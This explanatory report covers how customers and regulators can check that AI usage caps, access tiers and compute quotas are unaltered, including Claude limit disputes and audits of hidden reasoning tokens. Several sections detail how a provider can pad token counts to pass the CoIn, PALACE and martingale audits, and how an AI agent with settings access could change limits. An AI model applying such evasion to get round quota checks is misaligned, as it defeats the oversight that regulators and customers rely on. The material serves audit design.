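# Verifying that AI usage limits, access tiers and compute quotas have not been altered

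## Usage caps, access tiers and compute quotas, and who could change them

Companies that run AI models over the internet limit each customer's use of them. A usage cap is the most service a customer can use in a given period, counted in requests, tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) or the provider's own units. An access tier is a class of account that may use only certain models or functions. A compute quota is the most computation or accelerator time that a user, project or organization may use. It can come from a cloud contract, an employer or, in proposals for governing AI, a law or treaty. Verifying such a limit means checking, from outside the company that enforces it, that the limit in force is still the one that somebody promised or required.

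In commercial services, usage caps, access tiers and compute quotas are linked. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, caps the requests, input tokens and output tokens that customers of its programming interface (API) can use per minute. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, all three caps depend on an organization's usage tier, which rises automatically as the organization uses more. Whoever moves an organization to another tier therefore changes all of its caps at once.

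Other tiers sort customers by risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests from the general public. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. With this kind of tier, someone can remove a safeguard by editing a single field in an account record, without changing the model, and an inspector who checked only the model's identity would miss the edit.

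### Rule, counter and gate

Each of these limits has three parts. The rule is the stated value, such as 60 requests a minute. The counter is the record of use so far. The gate is the code, or in some designs the circuit, that compares the two and blocks further use. Customers who use Claude through AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can see all three in ordinary traffic. AWS documents response headers that give the maximum requests per minute (the rule), the requests remaining in the current window (the counter) and the time of the next reset. When a customer exceeds a limit, the gate returns error 429 with the name of the limit and a waiting time. All of this information comes from the side that enforces the limit, so it is convenient for customers but does not on its own verify that the limit is unaltered.

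Altering any part of a usage limit changes the effective limit, which is the amount of service a customer can get before a refusal. A provider can change the rule itself, or it can leave the published number alone and change the counter, because counters apply weights to usage. In August 2025, Anthropic's Priority Tier, which reserves capacity for a customer, counted each token read from the cache as 0.1 token, each token written to a five-minute cache as 1.25 and each token written to a one-hour cache as 2. A call that read 100,000 cached tokens therefore used 10,000 tokens of capacity for that reading. If Anthropic had raised the weight to 0.2, the same reading would have used 20,000, and a customer making only such calls could have made half as many within the same limit.

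Providers can also change counters in the customer's favour. In April 2026, after complaints about its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic admitted to three engineering missteps and, as Fortune (2026) reported, said it would reset usage limits for all subscribers. Such a reset returns the count to zero without changing the limit itself.

A usage limit can fail even when the recorded limit and the usage count are both correct, for instance if the code that compares them skips certain accounts or client programs. PYMNTS reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had blocked third-party tools that impersonated its official client to get around flat-rate subscription limits. The recorded limits and usage counts were presumably correct in that case, but the enforcement code had been accepting traffic from tools it should have blocked.

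People can also get around a cap through the link between a person and an account. Anthropic sets API limits per organization, and a person with two subscriptions has two counters. The blog post *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) mentions a commenter who runs a set of top-level Claude subscriptions for $800 a month and estimates that they yield about $12,000 worth of tokens at API prices. This user has multiplied their personal cap without altering any rule, counter or gate. That is a pricing question for a company selling subscriptions, but it is a loophole in a quota meant to restrain a particular person or organization. A check of such a quota therefore has to establish who is behind each account as well as whether usage is counted correctly.

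### A token bucket, worked through

A common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket, which Anthropic uses for the Claude API, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The tokens in this name are permissions and have nothing to do with word fragments. The bucket holds at most *b* permissions and starts full. The system adds *r* permissions a second until the bucket is full again. Each request removes one, and a request that arrives at an empty bucket gets a refusal. Starting from a full bucket, a customer can get at most

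*b* + *r* × *t*

requests through in *t* seconds. With a burst allowance of 10 and a refill of 1 a second, that makes 10 + 60 = 70 requests in the first minute. If someone lowers the refill to 0.9 a second, the most the customer can get is 10 + 54 = 64.

The tester cannot identify the alteration from the number 64 alone, because cutting the burst allowance from 10 to 4 and leaving the refill unchanged also gives 64 in the first minute. Testing for a second minute distinguishes the two changes, since the total is then 118 requests with the slower refill and 124 with the smaller burst allowance. A change to the counter can also produce nearly the same first-minute total. If the counter deducts 1.1 permissions per request, the original bucket admits 63 requests in the first minute, even though both published values are unchanged.

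An unaltered rate limit can also reject requests that its stated rule appears to allow. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can cause errors even if the total for the minute stays well under 60. Until a tester knows the burst allowance, a rejected request alone is weak evidence that the limit has been altered.

### Who can make the change, and who gains

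The provider sets the limit and usually also runs the software that counts usage and enforces the limit. Where the model runs on another company's machines, that company could also change the limit. In this report, "host" means the party that runs the software, or owns the machines, on which the limit takes effect.

Inside either company, an employee with administrator rights can change a setting that the company never decided to change. So can an AI agent, a program in which a model issues commands on its own, if it has write access to the settings. Customers also have administrators. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes how an organization's owners can use software to change users, roles and projects. OpenAI's *Audit logs* lists events for updating and deleting a rate limit, with a field for the actor, which can be an API key or a session. If an agent used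 an administrator's key, the log would presumably record the key as the actor. Such a log helps a customer against its own rogue employee or agent, but much less against OpenAI, which writes the log. A regulator can require a rule but normally has no access to the systems that count usage and enforce limits.

A seller gains if the counter overstates use, while a host under a legal quota gains if it understates use. Suppose the counter records *k* units for every unit of real use, so that a limit of *L* units allows *L*/*k* units of real use. If *k* is 1.25, a customer who paid for 100 units gets 80, and then has to wait or buy more. If *k* is 0.8, a host with a quota of 100 units can run 125 units of computation and still report full compliance.

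Over-counts and under-counts also leave different evidence. An over-count charges for use that never took place, and a customer who kept a record of every call can point to the false charge. An under-count leaves out real use, so every entry in the host's record may be true, and the customer who received the unrecorded computing has no reason to complain. To catch it, the regulator needs a total from another source, such as the known capacity of the machines. A method that protects subscribers well may therefore be no help to a regulator looking for under-counts.

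Legal quotas on running AI models remain largely a proposal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, reviews the existing thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit used to total AI computation), and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Neither attached any duty to the computation used to run the finished model. These thresholds trigger obligations rather than limit computation, but a developer close to one has the same reason to undercount as it would under a cap.

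### What the large providers show their customers

Ansari reviewed four providers' documentation as it stood in May 2026. All four give customers token counts for their calls and publish numerical limits.

| Provider | Usage records | Limits and controls | Logs and identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Input, output, cache-write, cache-read and thinking tokens for each call | Tier 1: 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute; Tier 4: 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens | Security certifications; identity documents in defined circumstances |
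| OpenAI | Reasoning tokens in the response data | Six measures, among them requests and tokens per minute and per day; six tiers, the highest after $1,000 of payments | Audit logs for administrators; abuse-monitoring logs kept 30 days by default |
| Google Vertex AI | Usage data with each response | A quota for each measure, editable in the cloud console | Log of administrators' actions always on; log of data access only if enabled |
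| AWS Bedrock | The model developer's counts, passed on, plus AWS billing data | Quotas by region and model, adjustable in a dashboard | CloudTrail audit log |

The tiers in these systems set rates and can also restrict access to models. Ansari notes that Vertex AI customers must complete an explicit consent step before using the most advanced Claude models, including the Mythos and Fable lines.

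Ansari rates per-call accounting and rate limiting as deployable today, meaning that a commercial product exists. He gives much lower ratings for whether the figures would be reliable if the host were dishonest. Even so, API customers are fairly well placed to check their limits, because the rule is a number and every response includes a count. They can add up their own calls and compare. Subscribers on flat monthly plans have far less information to check against, as two changes to Claude's limits in 2026 showed.

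### Why a check needs a recorded baseline

On 29 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25% from 14 September. Saini (2026) accurately reported the increase in the headline *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. But subscribers had been receiving a temporary 50% boost since 13 May, which would end when the permanent rise began. If the old standard limit is 100, their limit would fall from 150 to 125. Anthropic itself described this as a 17% reduction from the limits then in force, in a statement that Reece (2026) reproduced the same day.

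Accounts differ on how Anthropic disclosed the 17% cut to Claude Code's weekly limits. The AI Downside's *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) relayed a report by the news site BleepingComputer that Anthropic had deleted its first announcement and spelled out the cut only in a second version. But paddo found the original thread still online, with the 17% figure in its second post and the same timestamp on both posts. Notebookcheck also placed the admission in a threaded reply, which fits paddo's account better. A dated copy saved by a third party within minutes of the announcement would have settled the question.

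Anthropic's temporary boost to Claude Code's weekly limits had a changing end date over the summer. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave the last day as 19 July. By late August, Anthropic had retitled the help page *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) and changed the last day to 31 August. paddo counts four end dates, from 13 July to 13 September. In both versions of the page, Anthropic promised that limits would return to their standard levels afterwards. The September limit was 25% higher than that promised level but 17% lower than the limit in August, so subscribers could fairly call it better or worse depending on which of the two they had recorded.

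Nobody outside Anthropic knew the size of the standard limit, represented here as 100. Anthropic last stated its standard limits in 2025, in hours per week and for models it has since replaced, and paddo concludes that no outsider can say what 125 means in tokens. This matters more than the argument about tone. If the standard had fallen from 100 to 90 during the summer, the boosted limit would have been 135 and the new one 112.5, and both of Anthropic's percentages would still have been correct. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the announcements alone could not rule it out.

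A subscriber who tracked only the weekly total would have missed the change of March 2026. On 26 March an Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, wrote on X that subscribers would reach their five-hour session limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, while weekly limits stayed the same. He expected about 7% of users to hit session limits they would not have hit before, as TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reported. According to the fuller wording quoted by Geeky Gadgets, only the distribution of the weekly amount was changing. Shihipar wrote both of adjusting the limits and of moving through them faster, so it is unclear whether Anthropic lowered the limits or counted usage faster, though the effect on subscribers is the same. Anthropic later dropped the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max plans and doubled the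 tool's five-hour limits, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Anyone trying to measure the March change had a second change to contend with. From 13 to 28 March Anthropic was doubling usage outside those same weekday hours, and the extra did not count toward the weekly limit, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). So a subscriber who compared a morning with an afternoon on 27 March was looking at two alterations at once, and one who compared that afternoon with the following Monday's saw the promotion end. Even the hours were in doubt by one. The promotion page put the window at noon to 6 p.m. GMT and Shihipar put it at 1 to 7 p.m. (With American clocks already on summer time, noon was correct.)

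In addition to a percentage, a useful baseline therefore needs the amount, the unit and any weights, the length of the window, the hours when the limit applies, the plan, and the date these details were recorded.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A written baseline is of little use if the host can quietly rewrite it. Three cryptographic tools make such rewriting visible.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. If someone changes 150 to 125 in the file, about half of those bits change, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same hash. A customer who keeps the 64 characters can check a settings file against them years later, but the hash needs to be stored somewhere the host cannot change it. If the only copy is on the host's server, whoever edits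 the file can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

A digital signature ties a statement to its signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If a provider signs one statement that an account's limit on 1 June was 150 and another that it was 125, a customer with both can prove the contradiction to a court or a journalist. The signatures don't show that either statement is true, since a provider can also sign a false count. A signature is also useful only to those who can verify it. Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces, but Ansari describes the purpose as letting Anthropic's own API recognise a block when a customer sends it back. The signature gives third parties no proof of the block's origin.

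A commitment lets a provider fix a value now and disclose it later. The provider hashes the limit together with a long random number and publishes only the hash. The random number prevents readers from finding the limit by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match. Later the provider discloses the limit and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash. The provider cannot substitute another limit at that stage, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash. For example, Anthropic could have committed in May to the number of tokens behind its standard weekly limit, kept the number from competitors all summer, and disclosed it with the random number to an auditor in September. The auditor would then know which number Anthropic had fixed in May, but not whether the gate had applied it.

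All three tools can detect an alteration, but none can prevent an administrator from making one. Engineers call a system tamper-evident if an alteration leaves a detectable trace, and tamper-resistant if the alteration is hard to make. Tamper resistance requires other measures, such as a second person's approval, a separately controlled machine or a chip that blocks the change. Detection helps only if someone checks the system against a baseline and a remedy still works once they find the alteration. A refund is enough for a subscriber who has lost a sixth of a week's usage. But if a quota is meant to limit the size of a training run and the alteration is proved only after the run ends, the developer still has the trained model. A regulator enforcing such a quota would want either to prevent alterations or to detect them quickly enough to interrupt the run.

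## What users can measure from outside the service

### Probing a cap until refusal

The simplest way to check a usage cap is to send requests until the service rejects one. Anthropic's lowest API tier allows 50 requests a minute. A tester on that tier can send small, identical requests slightly faster than the limit and count the successes in each minute. After a minute or two, once any burst allowance is used up, the count should settle near 50. This tests the rule, the counter and the gate together.

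The result holds only for the account that ran the probe. A regulator whose test account was cut off at exactly the stated limit would still not know the limit on the provider's largest customer. Probing can also be expensive, since a tester on Anthropic's Tier 4 might have to send and pay for 10 million input tokens in one minute to reach the limit.

Subscription plans often have no published number to compare measurements with. Anthropic describes its Max plan as five or twenty times the usage of Pro, depending on the price. To test such a multiple, a subscriber has to exhaust a Pro account and a Max account at the same hour with the same task. Even a perfect match would not show that the allowances are unaltered, because if Pro falls from 100 units to 80 and Max from 2,000 to 1,600, the ratio is still 20.

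The multiple also needs a stated period. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* describes a class action of 8 September 2026, which accuses Anthropic of not making clear that "5x or 20x" applies to the five-hour session and that there are also weekly limits. In an earlier suit over the same plans, from June, the plaintiff alleges that a single five-hour session used 15% of his weekly allowance and that subscribers can hardly measure what they get, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. At that rate, fewer than seven full sessions would use up the weekly allowance, although a week has room for 33. Both suits are only allegations so far, but they point to an easy mistake. A tester who compared Pro with Max over one session could confirm the twentyfold ratio and miss the weekly limit.

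A cap that varies with load is even harder to measure. After Anthropic's change of March 2026, a probe at 10 a.m. Pacific time on a weekday and a probe at noon measured different limits. The Letter Two (2026) relayed a complaint that a one-word greeting had used 13% of a session. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reports that Lydia Hallie of Anthropic attributed the rapid usage mainly to tighter limits at peak hours and sessions with very long contexts. The context is the text that the model takes in with each message, so a greeting at the end of a long session can use far more of the limit than the same greeting in a new one. Hallie also said that the Opus model uses up limits about twice as fast as Sonnet 4.6, and that Anthropic had fixed some bugs, none of which had led to incorrect billing.

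A fair comparison between test runs needs the same script, model and program version, a new session for each run, and the same hour and weekday. Load can still vary between runs. If the provider doesn't publish how the limit depends on load, the tester can distinguish a busy week from a permanent cut only by repeating the probe over a longer period.

Some caps switch customers to a lesser model instead of refusing their requests, so a customer who waits for an error message will miss them. PYMNTS lists model downgrades among the controls that providers were tightening in March 2026. The loss of a whole function is much easier to notice and can be detected without statistics. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a developer on Anthropic's $20 plan lost Claude Code within days of subscribing.

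Users can also stop using the account and check whether the meter still rises. Grant De Swardt, a British consultant with a Max subscription, switched off everything connected to Claude in August 2026 and saw his used allowance rise from 45% to 55%. This showed that something other than his own work was using the allowance, but he could not tell whether the cause was theft or a faulty counter, because he saw only a total and Anthropic's support staff did not give him a breakdown by time, session or task. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported Anthropic's finding that someone had used a stolen session key to run other people's requests through his account.

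### How many measurements a cut takes

Repeated probes of an unchanged subscription limit rarely give the same number, since tasks differ and the provider weights tokens differently. A tester therefore has to compare averages. Let *c* be the relative variation of one measurement (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and *d* the relative drop in the limit. The tester then needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*c*/*d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*c*/*d*)²

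measurements before the suspected change and the same number after it. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop, and the factor 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With *c* = 0.3, an illustrative value, the formula gives:

| Drop in the limit | Measurements needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 4 |
| 50% | about 6 |
| 20% | about 35 |
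| 17% (one-sixth) | about 51 |
| 10% | about 141 |

The first rows slightly understate the number of measurements needed, because the formula uses a large-sample approximation. An exact test for a 60% drop would need five or six. The smaller drops in the lower rows are much harder to detect. Someone who exhausts a weekly limit gets one measurement a week, so a single subscriber with this much variation would have needed about a year of records both before and after the one-sixth cut of September 2026 to detect it. The boosted limit that preceded the cut lasted only four months.

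Reducing the variation *c* is usually better than collecting more data. If a scripted task lowers *c* from 0.3 to 0.1, detecting a 10% drop takes about 16 measurements instead of 141. A subscriber can also save time by running a fixed task and reading the provider's percentage meter instead of using up the allowance, but this relies on the provider's own counter, which is one of the things being tested.

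### The January 2026 dispute over Claude Code

In early January 2026, Claude Code users complained that they were reaching their limits much sooner than before. The Register reported the dispute, and two other outlets relayed its account. According to the Ukrainian site Highload's *Розробники знову скаржаться на несподівані обмеження в Claude Code*, many users had analysed their own logs and concluded that token limits had fallen by about 60%. One user suspected that Anthropic was saving money before going public. Anthropic rejected the claim and said that users were noticing the end of a holiday bonus.

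Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled both the five-hour and weekly limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers from 25 to 31 December. The end of this bonus would by itself have lowered their limits by 50%. A 60% drop from the doubled level would leave 80% of the standard limit, so if users compared January with the holiday week, the dispute is about a one-fifth cut in the standard limit. If they compared January with early December, the end of the bonus would explain none of the drop, and the standard limit itself would have fallen by 60%. The relayed reports omit the comparison period.

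Suppose a user had four measurements from the holiday week and four from January, with *c* = 0.3, and found a drop of 60%. This sample is enough to show that the limit fell, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 43% to 77%, so the result is also compatible with Anthropic's explanation. To distinguish a fall to 80 from a fall to 100, the user would need about 35 measurements from each period. Even with round-the-clock use, the holiday week had room for only 33 complete five-hour windows and one weekly window.

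Users could have pooled their logs to exceed that number. But pooling adds a bias that a larger sample doesn't remove, because people who noticed nothing unusual had little reason to analyse their logs and post the results.

Users also suspected Claude Code itself. Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* reported that going back to an older version helped some developers, though others disagreed. Logs that record tokens as well as time can help test this explanation. If a new version were wasteful, it would use more tokens for the same task, so the user would reach the limit sooner but after the same total number of tokens. A cut to the limit would lower that total. So would a shift toward tokens that count more heavily against the limit, such as when a user moves from Sonnet to Opus, so a lower total doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule.

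Team and Enterprise customers would have made a useful control group, because Anthropic excluded them from the holiday bonus. Techzine mentioned reports from business accounts that were also reaching their limits faster than expected. If those accounts were on Team or Enterprise plans, the end of the bonus can't explain what they saw, and at least some of the complaints had another cause. Nobody seems to have published a measured comparison between these customers and those who received the bonus. Anthropic said it was investigating and had not found a structural error in how it handled tokens.

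The official meter was little help, and users complained of missing or incomplete usage statistics. Anthropic's *Claude subscription usage limits not visible in Claude.ai and Claude Code* (2026) records an incident on 7 January in which the display failed for about ten hours. During that time, the only usage record subscribers had was any log they kept themselves.

The logs were enough to show a large fall after New Year, but not a hidden cut on top of the expired bonus. Anthropic's denial did not rule out such a cut. The best evidence would have come from running the same scripted task many times in early December, before the doubling, and again in January.

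### Which model answers

Users cannot tell by counting requests whether the provider has changed what they get for each one. For example, an account may nominally still have access to a tier's best model while a cheaper model answers some of the requests. Researchers call this model substitution, and most of their tests for it compare samples of text. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence, but each model has its own pattern of word frequencies over many answers.

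One such test targets relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sends the same short prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted reference and to the suspect relay. Each prompt has a limited range of answers, so the tester can sort the replies into categories and apply a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts could come from the same distribution. If the reference answers "7" in 60 of 100 requests for a random digit and the relay does so in 40 of 100, the chi-squared statistic is 8. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries if both ran the same model.

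A relay may recognise some of the prompts as a test and forward only those to the genuine model. The paper therefore combines the results of all prompts with the Cauchy combination test, which gives great weight to a few extreme p-values. If nine of ten prompts show no anomaly, with a p-value of 0.5 each, and the tenth has a p-value of 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.001. A plain average would hide the anomaly. If the relay recognises every prompt, the test cannot detect the substitution.

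Rank-based tests need fewer repetitions of any one prompt, which also makes the test traffic look more like ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues proposed the rank-based uniformity test in 2025. The tester runs the genuine model locally to generate, for example, 20 answers to a prompt, gets one more from the suspect service, and gives each answer a numerical score. If the same model produced all 21, the service's answer is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. Over hundreds of different prompts, the ranks should then spread evenly, and a cluster at one end suggests that the service is running a different model.

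Partial substitution is harder to detect than a complete swap. If a provider diverts one request in ten, a sample of 20 requests has a 12% chance of containing no diverted answers. In the random-digit example, the relay's frequency of "7" would move from 60% to 58%, and detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more sensitive test, which scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model and examines the tail of the distribution, where answers from a different model are likely to fall. The paper reports detecting 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for a few cents in API charges and some minutes of local computing.

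A test that demanded identical output would falsely accuse some honest companies, because they serve the same model in many legitimate ways. Mei and colleagues tried the API-TAIL test on 26 ordinary honest services, covering two model families, and it met its false-alarm criterion on all of them. This is encouraging, but with only 26 services tested, the true failure rate could still be up to about 11%.

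These tests miss several kinds of change, including a model swap in the middle of a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies models that take on another model's identity from text already in the conversation, and warns that relays could use this effect to conceal a substitution. A tester who sends only single questions would not encounter this problem. The tests also miss a change of access tier without a change of model, as between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their answers to ordinary prompts should look alike, so a tester would have to send requests that only one of the two refuses.

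The tests also need a reference, which limits who can use them. For an open model such as Llama, anyone can run a copy locally as the reference. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service, which works for checking a reseller but not the developer. A customer who suspects that OpenAI or Anthropic has quietly changed the model behind a tier needs answers recorded under the same name before the suspected change, so this check also depends on a dated baseline.

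### Three audits of hidden token counts

A customer who has the text and the provider's published tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can roughly check the provider's token count. This check doesn't work for reasoning models, because they write a long working-out before the answer, which the provider usually charges for but shows at most in summary. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each visible one in four OpenAI models. At a ratio of 25, the customer can see about 4% of the output tokens on the bill. If the provider overstates the number of hidden tokens, the customer reaches a usage cap early and has no text to check the count against.

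Three proposed audits check the reported length of a model's hidden reasoning. CoIn uses a sealed record of the reasoning, PALACE predicts how long the reasoning should have been, and a statistical test based on martingales checks whether the reported lengths are too high on average.

In CoIn, the provider divides the hidden text into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It uses a program chosen by the auditor to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each token and each block. The provider then hashes the embeddings and combines the hashes in pairs, level by level, until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash commits the provider to every entry in it. When a customer disputes a bill, the auditor requests randomly selected entries and their neighbouring hashes, then recomputes the final hash to confirm that the entries were in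 the tree from the start.

A provider could fill the tree with nonsense, so CoIn also checks meaning. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the final answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor draws another block, and if no block passes, the customer can ask the provider to reveal the reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested *CoIn* on public reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. It caught up to 94.7% of the inflated records on average when fabricated tokens outnumbered genuine ones three to one, but 40.1% when 10% of tokens were fabricated.

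Genuine reasoning can also look irrelevant, because models explore ideas that lead nowhere. The block-to-answer network classified only 87.9% of genuine blocks correctly. A false alarm forces the provider to disclose text that it wanted to keep from competitors. CoIn also needs the provider's active cooperation, so a customer cannot use it alone.

PALACE, introduced in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), needs less from the provider during the audit itself. It uses a small language model trained to estimate the hidden token count from the prompt and the visible answer. A router first sorts the prompt by subject (mathematics, code, medicine or general) and picks the version of the estimator trained for that subject. The auditor flags a bill if the reported count differs too much from the estimate.

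The length of reasoning is hard to predict. In Sun and colleagues' position paper, simple neural networks came within 25% of the true count in fewer than a third of cases. PALACE did better, and in one reported setting came within 33% of the true count 63.81% of the time. Because single estimates are still often far off, the method works best on totals over many calls, where errors can cancel if the estimator has no consistent bias. PALACE also needs samples of real prompts, reasoning and answers from a provider to learn how that provider's model behaves.

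The martingale test covers a narrower case, in which the customer can see the text but not how the model divided it into tokens. A model may have produced "Morocco" as one token, but the provider could report three, "Mor", "oc" and "co", without changing the visible word. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes the test. An auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities can estimate the average number of tokens the model would use for exactly that text and compare it with the reported number.

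Let *E* be the reported count minus the estimate. The auditor starts a running score *M* at 1 and multiplies it by (1 + *λE*) after each response, where *λ* is a small positive number. The score rises when the reported count exceeds the estimate and falls when it is below. If the provider is honest, *M* is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next response equals its current value, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore flags the provider when *M* passes 20.

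If a provider adds two tokens to every response and *λ* is 0.07, the score grows by an average of 14% with each response. Without noise, it would pass 20 after about 23 responses. In their experiments, which included noise, Velasco and colleagues detected dishonest reporting within about 70 responses. None of their 150 audits of each honest provider raised a false alarm. The test can also run on old bills, so a provider that stops cheating when it hears of an audit may still get caught. But the providers tested were all simulations running small open models, and auditing a commercial service would require privileged access to the model.

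### How much inflation the audits let through

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods against a provider that knows how the audit works and adapts to it. The tests used public datasets, and the paper accused no company of cheating. The table below shows the average inflation that went undetected under each method, in the setting most favourable to the provider. The third column applies each figure to a cap of 100 units, assuming the cap counts only the inflated tokens.

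| Audit | Undetected inflation | Real use within a cap of 100 | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | 1,469% | 6.4 | The reasoning record it submits; it can also try out the auditor's scoring beforehand |
| PALACE | 247% | 28.8 | The visible answer and the data that train the estimator |
| Martingale test | 50.85% | 66.3 | The reported counts; it can simulate the test in advance |

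The earlier detection rate of 94.7% measures how often CoIn catches several types of padding that Sun and colleagues had fixed in advance. Hoque and colleagues searched for padding that passes, so their result does not contradict that rate. They found that material closely related to the genuine reasoning scores well on meaning even if the model never generated it for that request, or generated it only once. The Merkle tree does not prevent the attack, because it proves only that the provider has not changed the record since submitting it. Eight variants of the attack got past both of CoIn's decision rules, with average inflation between 537% and 1,469%. The experiments covered short reasoning records of two to seven blocks, and the shorter ones generally allowed more relative inflation.

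The 247% for PALACE depends on a stronger assumption, that the provider has tampered with the auditor's training data. It measures how far the auditor's estimate rises on responses that exploit the tampering. Using independent training data would prevent this attack. But the provider still writes the visible answer, and longer wording with the same meaning raised the estimate by 30.30% on average. At that rate, a customer with a monthly cap would notice losing almost a quarter of it.

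The martingale test has a weakness in how it combines evidence. It multiplies its score at each step, whereas a bill adds up the counts. If one step raises the score by 60% and the next lowers it by 50%, the changes sum to plus 10%, but the score falls to 0.8 of its starting value. A mixture of overstated and understated counts can therefore increase the total bill while the score stays low. Hoque and colleagues obtained their 50.85% over 1,000 responses in this way, with the full reasoning text visible. Velasco and colleagues had proved that a test with a constant *λ* detects cheating if the average overstatement is large enough relative to its variance, but widely varying reports can fail to meet that condition.

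The two papers' findings on honest reports are harder to reconcile. Velasco and colleagues prove that their estimate of the token count is correct on average when the auditor has the exact probabilities, and their honest providers showed no apparent drift. Hoque and colleagues found that estimates mostly exceeded the true count on several collections of reasoning text, which gave a dishonest provider more room to overstate its count. A falling score alone would not show a bias, because a score that is repeatedly multiplied in a fair game typically falls even though its average stays at 1. The mostly negative differences between reported and estimated counts on single responses are better evidence of bias, and they suggest that an auditor should calibrate the test on texts like those being audited.

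Hoque and colleagues then measured several defenses for CoIn. Checking whether blocks have suspiciously similar scores would catch 95% of nearly exact repetitions but only 56% of those with slightly larger changes, and it would flag 7.4% of honest records. If 10 of 1,000 records were dishonest, all of the easily caught kind, the check would flag nine or ten of them and about 73 honest ones, so about eight in nine flags would be false. The paper sensibly recommends human review of flagged records instead of automatic rejection.

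Keeping the scoring network secret helped more. When the auditor chose it only after the provider had submitted its record, the share of machine-written fake blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%, and to between 0% and 5% for four of the five alternative networks. Fakes designed to satisfy several networks at once all failed, and the computing time needed to design them rose from about 27 minutes per sample for four networks to 62 minutes for six. These results cover only fabricated text, so they don't show that secret scoring stops a provider from reusing genuine reasoning, which probably fits its block and the answer under any reasonable scorer.

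The proposed remedies for the martingale test are less developed. An auditor could keep the threshold or the estimator secret, correct the estimates for bias, or check for reports that are too low as well as too high. Bias correction leaves room for inflation if it is too small and produces false accusations if it is too large. Checking in both directions might be the most useful remedy, since it targets the understated reports that the attack depends on, but it also requires careful calibration.

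### Why plausible evidence does not establish actual use

Each of these audits accepts a range of reports, because honest use varies. A dishonest provider that can run the audit in advance will submit the highest report that passes. The possible overcharge therefore depends on the top of the range, however accurate the method is on average. A better estimator or a stricter scorer lowers that limit, but the audit can still show only that a report is plausible, because many different amounts of computation could have led to the same answer.

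Hoque and colleagues conclude that a token count needs support from something outside the provider's control, such as attested software, a cryptographic proof of the computation or a repeat run by a third party. They discuss these options but do not build them. A separate meter that counts tokens and signs the total would work for visible text, but when reasoning is hidden, a provider could feed the meter padding and still get a valid signature. Even an accurate count can be excessive, because a provider can instruct its model to reason for longer than necessary. Hoque and colleagues treat that as a question of efficiency and exclude it, though it uses up a customer's fixed cap just as padding does.

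All three methods test for counts that are too high, and they offer almost no protection against a host that understates use to stay within a legal quota. Understated counts lower the martingale score, which moves it further from the level that triggers an alarm. PALACE could in principle flag a count that is too low, but only if the customer who received the free computing chose to submit it. A host that omits half of the reasoning from a CoIn tree can still supply a valid proof for every entry it kept.

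## Logs that reveal later editing

Outsiders can ask the host to log each event as it happens, in a form that makes later edits visible. They can then at least hold the host to its original account, instead of judging afterwards whether a reported number is plausible.

### Two logs for one limit

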